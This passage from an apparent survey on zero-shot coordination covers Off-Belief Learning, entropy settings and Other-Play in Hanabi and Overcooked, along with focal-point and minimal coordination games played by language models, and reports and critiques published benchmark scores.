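Off-Belief Learning gives agents a reason to share information because it assumes that partners acted randomly in the past but not that they will do so in the future. In Cat & Dog, the guessing game with the light and the wall, an agent that also expects a random partner in the future ends the game for 1 point, since a random Bob could not use anything Alice showed him. In the 2021 experiments, an agent trained with Off-Belief Learning removed the wall and scored 5, both with its own partner and with agents from other runs.

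Training an agent in Hanabi requires a second network that predicts the agent's hidden cards. The researchers first train this network on games between random players. The network then generates a possible hand that fits everything the agent has seen. The program simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply as if the agent held that hand, and the agent learns from the result. The real game continues and supplies new situations for training.

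Off-Belief Learning has only one solution for a given starting policy and amount of randomness in the choice of actions, because the solution can be worked out backwards from the last move. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from errors in training. This guarantee holds only when players take turns. If both players must act at once in a single step, Off-Belief Learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either of two equally good conventions.

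The agent described so far is level 1. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, and each higher level does the same with the level below it. Level-1 agents tend to give hints about useful cards, so a level-2 agent can infer that a card is useful because its partner mentioned it. Each run should add the same inferences in the same order, so the conventions should match across runs.

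Hu and colleagues tested these agents in 2021 both in ordinary cross-play and with a program that imitates human play. The program had learned to predict people's moves from about 241,000 two-player and 114,000 three-player games on an online platform. The three-player cross-play scores come from teams of agents from three different runs.

| Method | Two players: self-play | Cross-play | With imitation of human play | Three players: self-play | Cross-play | With imitation of human play |
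|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

At level 1, two players can reach nearly 21 points without any convention. Adding levels brings the self-play score close to that of Other-Play, and the agents lose very little when paired with agents from other runs. With three players, Other-Play loses more than six points in cross-play, while level 4 loses less than half a point.

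The scores with the imitation program are much lower, although the program plays reasonably well with copies of itself. Two copies score 21.01, and three score 17.46. With three players, going from level 1 to level 4 added 2.6 points in cross-play but brought no clear gain with the imitation program, where the differences between levels are within about two standard errors. So agents can become better partners for each other without becoming better partners for a program that imitates human play.

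Other-Play agents coordinated poorly with another test partner, which hinted by colour. Most Other-Play agents tell their partner to play a card by naming its rank, but one of the 12 in the original study named its colour. The researchers reproduced this style by giving the test partner extra reward for colour hints early in training. Other-Play agents scored 4.05 with this partner, while agents at level 4 of Off-Belief Learning scored 21.78. Both styles still work when the colours are relabelled, so Other-Play does not determine which one agents learn.

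### Keeping choices random during training

In 2025, Forkel and colleagues obtained very high cross-play scores in Hanabi by changing one setting, the entropy coefficient α, in an ordinary method called independent PPO. In this method, each agent improves its own policy in small steps while treating the others as part of its environment. Like many such methods, it gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices random, and α sets the size of that bonus. Randomness is measured by entropy, −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*), which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

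A private signal is useful only if the sender uses it consistently and the receiver acts on it. When both agents must act partly at random during training, such signals are unreliable, so the agents gain less from developing them. After training, the researchers remove the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action.

| Players | Self-play, low α | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
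|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low setting is 0.01, and the high setting is 0.05, except with five players, where it is 0.08. The low setting gives the higher self-play score in every row, but with four or five players, agents trained with it score almost nothing with partners from other runs. A different network design, which handles public and private information separately, raised the five-player cross-play score at the high setting to 23.59.

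For two players, 24.45 is slightly above the 24.30 that Forkel and colleagues give for the best earlier method. Each entry comes from only four or five training runs, so the runs could have agreed by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the gap shrank for every number of players, and agents with similar high settings of α also played well together.

Forkel and colleagues prove that, above some value of α, all runs reach the same policy, and that this policy doesn't depend on arbitrary labels. The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate entry for every situation and follows the exact direction of improvement. They withdrew a broader version of the proof, for learners that take larger and noisier steps, after finding a mistake in it. They still expect the broader result to hold.

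The shared policy can also be poor. In a version of Cat & Dog where the agents lose 3 points if Alice shows Bob the animal, enough randomness leads them to the safe solution of showing it, which earns 7. If they lose 8 points instead, showing the animal would still earn 2, while ending the game earns 1. But with that much randomness, Bob often guesses without using the information, so Alice learns to end the game. With less randomness, the agents return to private signals, and no level in between leads them to the best safe solution, which is still to show the animal.

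### Failures in unfamiliar situations

Two agents can also fail together even when their conventions don't differ. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues trained chains of agents. The first agent in a chain learned to play with a partner that moved at random, the second with the first, and so on up to a fifth. When they trained the agents one after another, the fifth scored 22.77 with the fourth agent from its own chain and 17.04 with fourth agents from other chains. The pairs lost all three lives in 0.4% of games within a chain and 19.8% across chains, though the second figure varied widely.

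In over 90% of the lost games, the agent estimated a high value for playing the card that lost the last life and low values for the safe alternatives. Cui and colleagues interpret such senseless estimates as a sign that the agent had reached situations it never encountered in training. They then trained all five agents at once, so that each had a partner whose play kept changing. The score with partners from other chains rose to 23.16, and the share of lost games fell to 0.6%.

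Replacing some of the partner's moves with random ones has a similar effect. Yu and colleagues replaced a fifth of the moves in the last part of training, and average cross-play scores rose for all three methods they tried, in one case from 7.70 to 11.38.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) uses the Button Game to show that agents trained by self-play can fail with unfamiliar partners even when they need no convention. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two lamps, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which of them lights up. Bob can therefore identify the animal from the lamp, whichever button Alice presses. But in self-play each Alice favours one button, so her training partner never learns what the other lamps mean. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed random buttons scored perfectly with all ten Alices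 in the test.

### Overcooked

The best-known case of this confusion is Overcooked, a benchmark that Carroll and colleagues based on the video game of the same name. Two cooks move around a small kitchen, put onions into pots, fetch plates and deliver soup, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. Compared with Hanabi, Overcooked adds movement, timing and division of work. The cooks get in each other's way in narrow passages, and each may wait for the other to bring an onion. But both see the whole kitchen, so neither needs signals from the other.

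Human partners expose the agents' weaknesses quickly. Gessler and colleagues tried out the trained agents in the simplest kitchen of the original online demonstration. When a person placed plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they had learned all the steps of making soup.

To test how much unfamiliar situations matter, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in the usual way and ten with extra starting positions. They repeatedly had all pairs of agents in the second group play together and saved every tenth moment as a new starting position. Each agent then continued training from these positions with only its own partner. Both groups had the same total amount of training.

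| Kitchen | Usual self-play | Usual cross-play | Self-play with extra starts | Cross-play with extra starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play was already good in two kitchens and improved greatly in the other three, although no agent had trained with an unfamiliar partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations caused most of the earlier failures, and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

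That conclusion is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. Gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remain, so real convention mismatches may also contribute. All ten agents also drew on the same set of starting positions, which may have made their habits more alike. The method can diagnose the problem, but developers who have never exchanged agents couldn't use it to fix the problem, because it requires games between their agents before training is complete.

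### OvercookedV2

The new benchmark limits what each cook can see and has several recipes. In many kitchens, only one cook can see which dish to make, and the other needs that information. Agents trained through self-play learn to signal it, for example by placing an ingredient on a particular counter, but partners they haven't trained with don't understand the signal.

The test kitchens differ in how unfamiliar partners can communicate the recipe. In some, a cook can give up some reward to press a button that displays the recipe to both cooks. Others have no button, but the cooks learn after each delivery whether the dish was right, so they could work out a code as they go. In a third type, a cook can only show the recipe by starting to cook it.

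Extra starting positions no longer solve the problem. In the simpler kitchen with a recipe button, agents from ordinary self-play scored 154 with their own partner and −55 with strangers. Agents with extra starting positions scored 156 and −17. Other-Play raised the score with strangers to 4 but lowered the score with their own partner to 122. Extra starting positions helped a lot only in the simpler of the two kitchens where cooks demonstrate the recipe, raising the score with strangers from 36 to 112.

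Gessler and colleagues also trained agents to work with a varied group of self-play agents and earlier versions of those agents. In the simpler button kitchen, the agents trained this way scored 46 with unfamiliar partners, the best cross-play result, but only 64 with their own copies. The gap is small mainly because they never became very good. In the kitchens where agents must develop a code during the game, a fixed policy that ignores the feedback cannot succeed, and none of the four methods came close to good self-play scores.

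*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) continues the work on these kitchens. Other-Play can leave agents with nothing to coordinate on, so the paper adds a way for each agent to tell what its partner is attending to.

### Whether a different seed is different enough

Tests that vary only the random seed are still common. For example, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) defines cross-play this way. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues compared such tests with what they call cross-implementation cross-play, in which the agents' code also differs.

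They used Other-Play with independent PPO in Yokai, which its developers proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They first compared three kinds of network, each with a low and a high entropy coefficient, and found that the kind without memory played much worse than the other two. They then created variants of the better networks by changing the details mentioned earlier, as well as the limits on how far one update can move the network, the number of batches per update and the weight that agents give to later rewards. The results come from the 11 variants that were strong enough in self-play.

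Agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 together, with a 95% interval from 4.61 to 5.17. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85, with an interval from 4.75 to 4.94. These intervals are compatible with an additional loss of about a third of a point, but not with a collapse like those in Hanabi.

This supports using seed tests when developers agree on Other-Play and differ only in such details. The evidence covers one game and one algorithm, and a result from Hanabi is a reason not to extend the conclusion further. In that game, an extra reward for colour hints early in training was enough to produce an Other-Play agent with which the others scored 4.05. The researchers added that reward on purpose, but a developer could make a similar change for other reasons.

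Agents sometimes score higher with partners trained by a different algorithm. Yu and colleagues found that SAD agents scored 14.12 with other SAD agents and 11.32 with agents from two other methods. Agents from a method called VDN improved from 7.70 to 9.97, because they were particularly bad partners for each other.

### Agents that never trained on the game

The score of 2.52 for SAD agents does not predict how two language models given the rules of Hanabi in a prompt would do, because those models have not practised with one partner for thousands of games. Results from Yu and colleagues show how much trained agents' scores depend on that practice. They paired 30 agents in all 900 combinations and estimated how often the new partner would choose the same move as the partner from training. This similarity correlated with the pair's score at 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the method. A language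 model that never had a training partner cannot be compared in this way.

Any player has a limited number of hints and may be tempted to read more into a hint than its literal content. Two language models could therefore interpret the same hint in conflicting ways, or in the same way if they learned from similar texts about the game. Experiments with trained agents can't show which is more likely. They are even less informative about how language models would handle unfamiliar situations, because a model with broad training may have fewer gaps than an Overcooked agent, or different ones.

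The remedies are also hard to transfer. Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and high entropy all change how an agent trains on a particular game, and Forkel and colleagues needed more than 40 hours on one graphics processor to train a single two-player Hanabi agent. Developers can't repeat this for every situation in which their agents may work with an unfamiliar partner. But they can put the principles into a prompt, for instance by asking agents to take hints literally and to avoid choices that depend on arbitrary labels. Better cross-play among three-player Hanabi agents brought no clear gain when they played with the agent that imitates human play, so a test of such a prompt should include partners that did not receive it.

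## Focal-point games: matching a partner's choice without communicating

Two language models that have never practised together may still make the same choice because they learned from similar text. The simplest test of this is a focal-point game, which works like the lever game with equal levers, except that both players see the same labels. If they play only one round, they can't build a convention from experience.

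### How people match

Thomas Schelling drew attention to focal-point games in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In a standard example, two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they name the same one. Random guessing succeeds only one time in 100, yet people often converge on numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100.

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) distinguishes two ways an option can stand out. It has primary salience if it appeals to people who aren't thinking about a partner, perhaps because they like it. It has secondary salience if players expect it to appeal to others. Someone who prefers tulips may still write "rose" when trying to name the same flower as a stranger.

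Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham to separate people's tastes from their expectations, using three instructions. Under "pick", participants simply chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to predict another participant's choice. Under "coordinate", they tried to match the choice of a partner who was also trying to match theirs.

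The three instructions help test two theories. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players predict what a less reflective person would pick and respond to that. In team reasoning, players ask which rule would work best if both followed it. Suppose a list contains four attractive seaside resorts and one industrial town. Few people would pick the town for themselves, so cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that players will settle on the most popular resort. Team reasoning could lead them to the town, because it is the only option that isn't a resort. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and colleagues conclude that people's reasoning depends on the context.

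### The coordination index

The usual score in these games is the coordination index, the share of pairs that match. If *n* players choose and m_j of them choose option *j*, the index is

CI = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose ten players choose among five options. Six choose A, two choose B, one chooses C, one chooses D and nobody chooses E. The sum is 6 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 32, and n(n − 1) is 90, so the index is 32/90, or about 0.36.

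Matching by chance is easier when there are fewer options, so researchers multiply the index by the number of options, *k*. This normalised index averages 1 if everyone chooses at random and equals *k* if everyone agrees. In the example it is 5 × 32/90, or 1.78.

A group can score well without agreeing on one option. If five of the ten players choose A and the other five choose B, the index is 40/90 = 0.44 and the normalised index is 2.22. That is higher than in the first example, although no option has a majority.

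### Language models on the same questions

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave the 14 Amsterdam questions and the 14 Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. They put each question to each model 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. Under "guess" and "coordinate", the prompt described the partner as another language model.

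The main analysis covers seven open-weight models: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. Under the "pick" instruction, these models as a mixed group agreed more often than people. Their lead shrank under the other two instructions. They kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but fell clearly behind on the Nottingham ones.

Aharon and colleagues also scored the Llama and Qwen models as separate families. The table gives the normalised index, averaged over the questions in each set. The "culture" columns show results when the prompt asked the model to answer as someone from the relevant city.

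| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Llama, culture | Qwen | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

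With this scoring, Llama is ahead of people in every row, and Qwen in every row but the last. This doesn't quite fit the researchers' summary, in which people are ahead of single model families on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate".

The models' large lead under "pick" is not evidence of coordination, because that instruction mentions no partner. People don't agree much because their tastes differ, whereas 90 runs of one model are more like one person answering 90 times, so they will agree if the model has stable preferences.

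People and models differ most on a few of the Nottingham questions. In one, players choose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. In another, the possible prizes are champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Under "coordinate", people chose money and scored 4.33, close to the maximum of 5. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored under "pick".

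The options in a third item are the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People trying to guess a partner's answer mostly chose 2000, but the models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. That rule does single out one option, but it produces a match only if the partner thinks of it too.

### More reasoning and a prompt about culture

Earlier research found that people match better when they can think more about the task. Aharon and colleagues tested whether the same is true of the two GPT-oss models, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. More reasoning didn't clearly improve scores and sometimes lowered them. In the logs, the larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced an elaborate argument but still chose the first option on the list.

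A model that thinks longer can also find reasons for a choice that its partner would miss. When told to consider Nottingham's culture, GPT-oss-120B with high reasoning often chose 1978, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. It chose red from a list of colours because that is the club's colour.

On average, though, the culture prompt helped, raising the mixed group's score to the human level or above in both cities. On the question about times of the week, the models now chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 under "coordinate". Two other prompts had little effect on the mixed group. One recommended choosing the option that differed most from the rest, and the other listed four properties that can make an option stand out, such as being central or extreme.

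The name "culture" covers several changes to the prompt. The new "coordinate" version told the model it was from the city, made its partner a person from the same place, and asked what the two of them would like to do or obtain. That question alone might be enough to favour Saturday night over Monday morning. Testing each change separately would show whether the models need any information about the city.

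Agreement among models can also rise while agreement with people falls. One Nottingham question offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match a partner mostly chose Florida. When the prompt recommended the option that differed most from the rest, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They therefore failed to match most people, although they scored 4.75 under "guess", compared with 2.77 for people.

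Aharon and colleagues combined answers from people and GPT-oss-120B to measure the effect of mixing them. Under "coordinate", the mixed group's normalised index was below the people-only index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the gap shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

These losses allow a rough estimate of how often a person and the model match. If half the answers come from each side, a quarter of the pairs are two people, a quarter are two runs of the model, and half are one of each. Writing H, G and X for the normalised scores of these three kinds of pair, the mixed group scores

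¼H + ¼G + ½X.

For Nottingham without the culture prompt, H is 2.18 and the mixed score is 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. G can't be much below 1, the value for random choice, so X is at most about 1.03. A person and GPT-oss-120B therefore matched no more often than if one of them had chosen at random.

The models did much better in the Bargaining Table, played on a 9 × 9 board. Two players independently choose which of them should get each of several disks. If they agree, that player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. This is not a common-payoff game, because each player would rather have the disk. But the board suggests a simple rule of giving each disk to the nearer player. Using recorded choices from an earlier experiment, Aharon and colleagues calculated that a person and GPT-oss-120B would earn about 61 points together, compared with about 51 for two people.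 More reasoning did not improve the result here either.

### Agreement within and between developers

Models from the same family agreed with each other more than models in the mixed group did. Models in a family usually share much of their training data and methods, so they are likely to have similar preferences. Part of the difference, however, arises because the index counts every pair of answers, including two answers from the same model, and such pairs make up a larger share of the total in a smaller pool.

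If one Qwen model always chose A and the other always chose B on a question with five options, the two would never match. But if each contributed 90 answers to the pool, about half of all pairs would come from the same model and therefore match, giving a normalised index of about 2.5. People averaged 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham, so two models that never match could appear to coordinate better than people.

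The mixed group of seven models has the same problem, because its pooled score could be respectable even if models from different developers never agreed. If each model contributes equally, about 35% of the pairs consist of two models from the same developer. If those pairs always agreed and the others never did, the group would score 1.7 on a question with five options, not far below the human average in Amsterdam.

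To measure agreement between developers, a tester should count only the pairs that cross that boundary. For models A and B, the expected match rate on one question is

Σ_j p_A(j) p_B(j),

where p_A(j) is the share of A's runs that choose option *j*. This is a cross-play score, and the same sum with A in both places is A's self-play score. Aharon and colleagues report neither score for individual pairs of models, although the results they released with their code should make both easy to calculate. Human scores don't have this problem as long as each person answers a question once, because every pair then consists of two different people.

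### Copies of one model

Some systems consist of copies of one model, such as a team of robots running the same software. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested whether copies can coordinate without communicating when they know they are copies. They told each of 13 models that the other player was the same model, showed it a table of payoffs and asked how likely it was to choose each action. This is self-play with text agents, so the results don't show how well different models would coordinate with each other.

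The test used seven types of two-player game with between two and ten actions. Only two of the types can be common-payoff games.

| Game | Rule | Common-payoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Both gain by choosing the same action | Yes, if both gain equally |
| Anti-coordination | Both gain by choosing different actions | Yes, if both gain equally |
| Stag hunt | A risky action pays most if both take it, and a safe action guarantees less | No, because a player who takes the risk alone earns less than the other |
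| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but each prefers a different match | No |
| Chicken | Each wants to hold firm, but the worst outcome is for both to do so | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, but both would earn more if both cooperated | No |
| Public goods | Both benefit from contributions, but each pays for its own | No |

The researchers also included control games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

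Results from the last four types in the table are hard to compare with the human experiments. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* reviews evidence that people coordinate very well on salient labels when every match pays all players the same. Battle of the sexes adds a conflict of interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good score shows that the copies were willing to cooperate, not that they could settle on a convention.

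Sinishaw and colleagues compare the players' combined payoff, *a*, with three reference values. O is the best possible combined payoff, W is the worst, and N is the payoff in the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. The score is

s = (a − N)/(O − N) if a ≥ N, and s = (a − N)/(N − W) otherwise.

The score runs from −1 for the worst outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium. In a matching game with ten equal actions, that equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, which produces a match 10% of the time. Copies that match 55% of the time score 0.5. Any preference the copies share beats this baseline.

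Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were the strongest models. Gemini reached the best combined payoff in five of the seven game types. Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, including coordination and anti-coordination, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. The other 11 models were open-weight, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their results varied widely. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B came close to the two leaders in the coordination game. Larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones. Giving players more actions did not make the two-player games clearly harder.

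Several open-weight models failed badly at anti-coordination, where copies of a model need to choose different actions. The preference that helps copies match also leads them to choose the same action when they should differ. Three Gemma models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. In a game with two equal actions, a score of −0.5 means that the copies chose different actions only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

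Sinishaw and colleagues' suggestion that the copies had nothing to tell them apart can't explain GPT-5.6 Luna's success. Two copies with identical prompts have the same probability p_j of choosing action j, so they differ with probability 1 − Σ_j p_j², which is at most 1 − 1/k for k actions. If all pairs of different actions earn the same reward, that maximum equals the baseline, and identical copies can't score above zero. Luna's score of at least 0.86 suggests that its copies did have some cue. The researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and if those names appeared in the prompts, Player 1 could take the first action and Player 2 the second. A model from another developer might not follow that convention.

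The researchers also tested two teams of two or three copies each. None of these games is common-payoff by design. In the one closest to a matching game, both teams earn more when they split across the actions in similar proportions. With two actions, the best score was only 0.13, shared by DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B. With three actions, every model scored below zero, even though the teams could have matched proportions exactly if every agent had chosen the same action. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that each extra action gives an agent many more possible divisions of its team to consider. They left the two strongest models, which might have done better, out of the team games because of the cost.

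### Habit or reasoning about the partner

A model that always chooses the first option matches every copy given the same list, without predicting its partner's choice. Aharon and colleagues found that the models chose the first option almost every time on the question about Colorado and Florida.

Presenting the options in three orders reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model always chooses the first of five options, and each order begins with a different one. Each of those three options then receives 30 of the 90 answers. If the researchers pool the answers, the normalised index is 1.63, higher than people scored under "pick" in either city. If two of the orders begin with the same option, the index is 2.75, above the human average under every instruction.

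Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels to prevent such a habit from looking like coordination. They don't say whether the two copies in a trial saw different rotations. If both saw the same one, copies that always choose the first action would still match every time. Shuffling the options separately for each player, as Hayler and colleagues do with their numbered levers, solves this problem. With *k* options, the habit then produces a match only one time in *k*, the same as random choice.

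Choosing the first option can be a reasoned decision. The models often explained that another language model would probably choose it too. If both players see the same list, that prediction is reasonable and choosing the first option is a useful convention. The prompts didn't mention that the order varied, so the models had no reason to doubt that the lists matched. A fairer test would tell both players that each list has its own order. A model that still chose the first option would then be following a habit despite having reason to know it wouldn't help the players match.

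Comparing "pick" with "coordinate" also helps, because only "coordinate" gives a reason to think about a partner. From "pick" to "coordinate", people's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's rose by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both, though Qwen's fell slightly with the culture prompt. So most of the agreement within these model families existed before the prompt mentioned a partner. The models may still have taken the partner into account, since keeping the first choice is sensible if the partner is likely to be a copy of the same model.

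A tester could check whether a model answers from habit or reasons about its partner by changing only the prompt's description of the partner, for example from a copy of the model to a model from another company or a person from Nottingham. A model answering from habit would give the same answer each time. A model that reasons about its partner should change its answer when it expects the partner to choose differently, and its new answers should match those of real partners of that kind more often than its original answer does.

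Testers can also change the options. If Texas replaced Ontario, a model that picks the odd one out would have to choose something else, while a model with a fixed preference for Florida would not. It is also useful to reword the options without changing their meaning, since wording can act as a cue in signalling games too.

Finally, a tester can keep the same list but require the players to choose different options. Copies of a model with identical prompts and no roles can do no better than choosing at random. If the prompt gives them roles, they can use those to divide the options. A model that matches its copies well in the original game and divides the options in this one has adjusted to the goal, because a fixed preference for one option would make the copies match in both games.

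## Minimal games that isolate why language-model agents miscoordinate

In the focal-point games, both players only had to name the same option. Agents that work together often need to do more, such as pass on what they have seen or wait while another goes ahead. To study these difficulties separately, Hayler and colleagues built and adapted a set of very small games for language models, where failures are easier to explain than in Hanabi. They describe success in these games as necessary but not sufficient for real-world coordination.

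The prompts explained cross-play to the models and instructed them to aim for a high cross-play score. Code agents were also told that poor coordination often comes from incompatible conventions and arbitrary ways of dividing roles.

### When a signal is worth the risk

Cat & Dog, which Hu and colleagues introduced together with Off-Belief Learning, lets a player calculate whether to rely on a convention. Removing the wall earns a certain −5 + 10 = 5 points. If Alice uses the light instead, the result depends on the probability *p* that Bob reads the light as she intends. The expected score is then

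10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

which is greater than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, *p* is 0.5 and the signal earns nothing on average.

Bob needs much less confidence than Alice. Once she has used the light, he can only guess or take half a point for declining, and guessing is better when *p* exceeds 0.525. Alice therefore can't count on Bob to decline when he is unsure. If she wants to avoid the risk, she has to decline herself.

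A common convention can be worth following even when it is bad for the group. Suppose 80% of agents turn the light on for a cat and 20% turn it on for a dog. With a random partner, agents in the majority average 20 × 0.8 − 10 = 6 points, more than the 5 they would earn by removing the wall. Agents in the minority average −6, which brings the population average down to 3.6. Signalling beats removing the wall for the whole population only when more than about 85% of agents share the convention.

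### One game, two "natural" conventions

In one recorded game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that nothing favoured either meaning of the light and concluded that it couldn't be sure how Bob would read it. But it expected another AI to aim for the full 10 points too, and it reasoned that an action usually stands for the first option, which was the cat, so it turned the light on.

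GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted the light as a warning. It called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed dog, which lost the team 10 points. It never considered declining to guess, which would have avoided that loss but earned only half a point. Alice made the larger mistake, because she could have secured 5 points without knowing anything about Bob.

### Text agents in self-play and cross-play

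Hayler and colleagues had two models each play 100 games of Cat & Dog in self-play as text agents. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and failed in 53% of games, while GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and failed in 9%. GPT-5.2 did better mainly because it removed the wall about 75% of the time.

When the researchers prompted models repeatedly from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast and Ministral-14B, a smaller model from the French company Mistral, turned the light on for both animals, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking did. Bob therefore couldn't use the light to tell which animal was there. This may be because a text agent has to answer only for the animal it sees. If it sees a cat, it can justify turning the light on as a sign for the first option, and if it sees a dog, as a warning. Each justification sounds reasonable, but using both gives the two animals the same signal.

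Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played very well. They almost always removed the wall as Alice, and as Bob they declined to guess if Alice had only used the light. Both are weaker at mathematics and programming than Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Their choices became much worse when the researchers switched off their reasoning, so their caution was not just a habit of picking the safe option.

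The next table shows results for pairs of newer and older models, with Alice's model on the left and Bob's at the top. Each cell is an average over only five games.

| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

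Pairs of different models averaged 2.9 points, and models paired with themselves averaged 4.5. Single cells are unreliable, but together they suggest how the games ended. The averages and their standard errors fit games with just three outcomes: 5 points when Alice removed the wall, 10 when Bob read the light correctly and −10 when he read it wrongly. If these were the only outcomes, Alice removed the wall in 45 of the 60 games between different models. In the other 15, Bob was right five times and wrong ten times. That is too few games to say that he did worse than a coin toss, but his success rate was far below the 75% needed for signaling to score as well on average as removing the wall.

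Gemini 3.1 Pro made the cautious choice of removing the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, so it scored 5 with every partner. The slightly older Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played Bob, it averaged only 3 points with the other models because some of them used the light.

### Code agents in self-play and cross-play

Hayler and colleagues collected six programs per game from each of five models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives the average scores for the games with a safe fallback.

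| Game | Safe fallback | Self-play | Cross-play, same model | Cross-play, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | 50 | 73.40 | 54.76 | 51.21 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

In Cat & Dog, most programs signal with the light. Many match the animals to the light's states in order, with the cat first, but the states have two plausible orders. Some programs put "on" before "off", so turning the light on means a cat, while others treat "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so turning it on means a dog. GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.54 with each other but, like Gemini's, lost points on average with programs from other models.

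Ad-Hoc Conventions is a ten-round version of Cat & Dog. Alice sees which of two levers, blue or red, is correct and can show Bob a square or a circle for free. She can also reveal the lever at a cost, which guarantees 50 points over the ten rounds. Three kinds of program were common:

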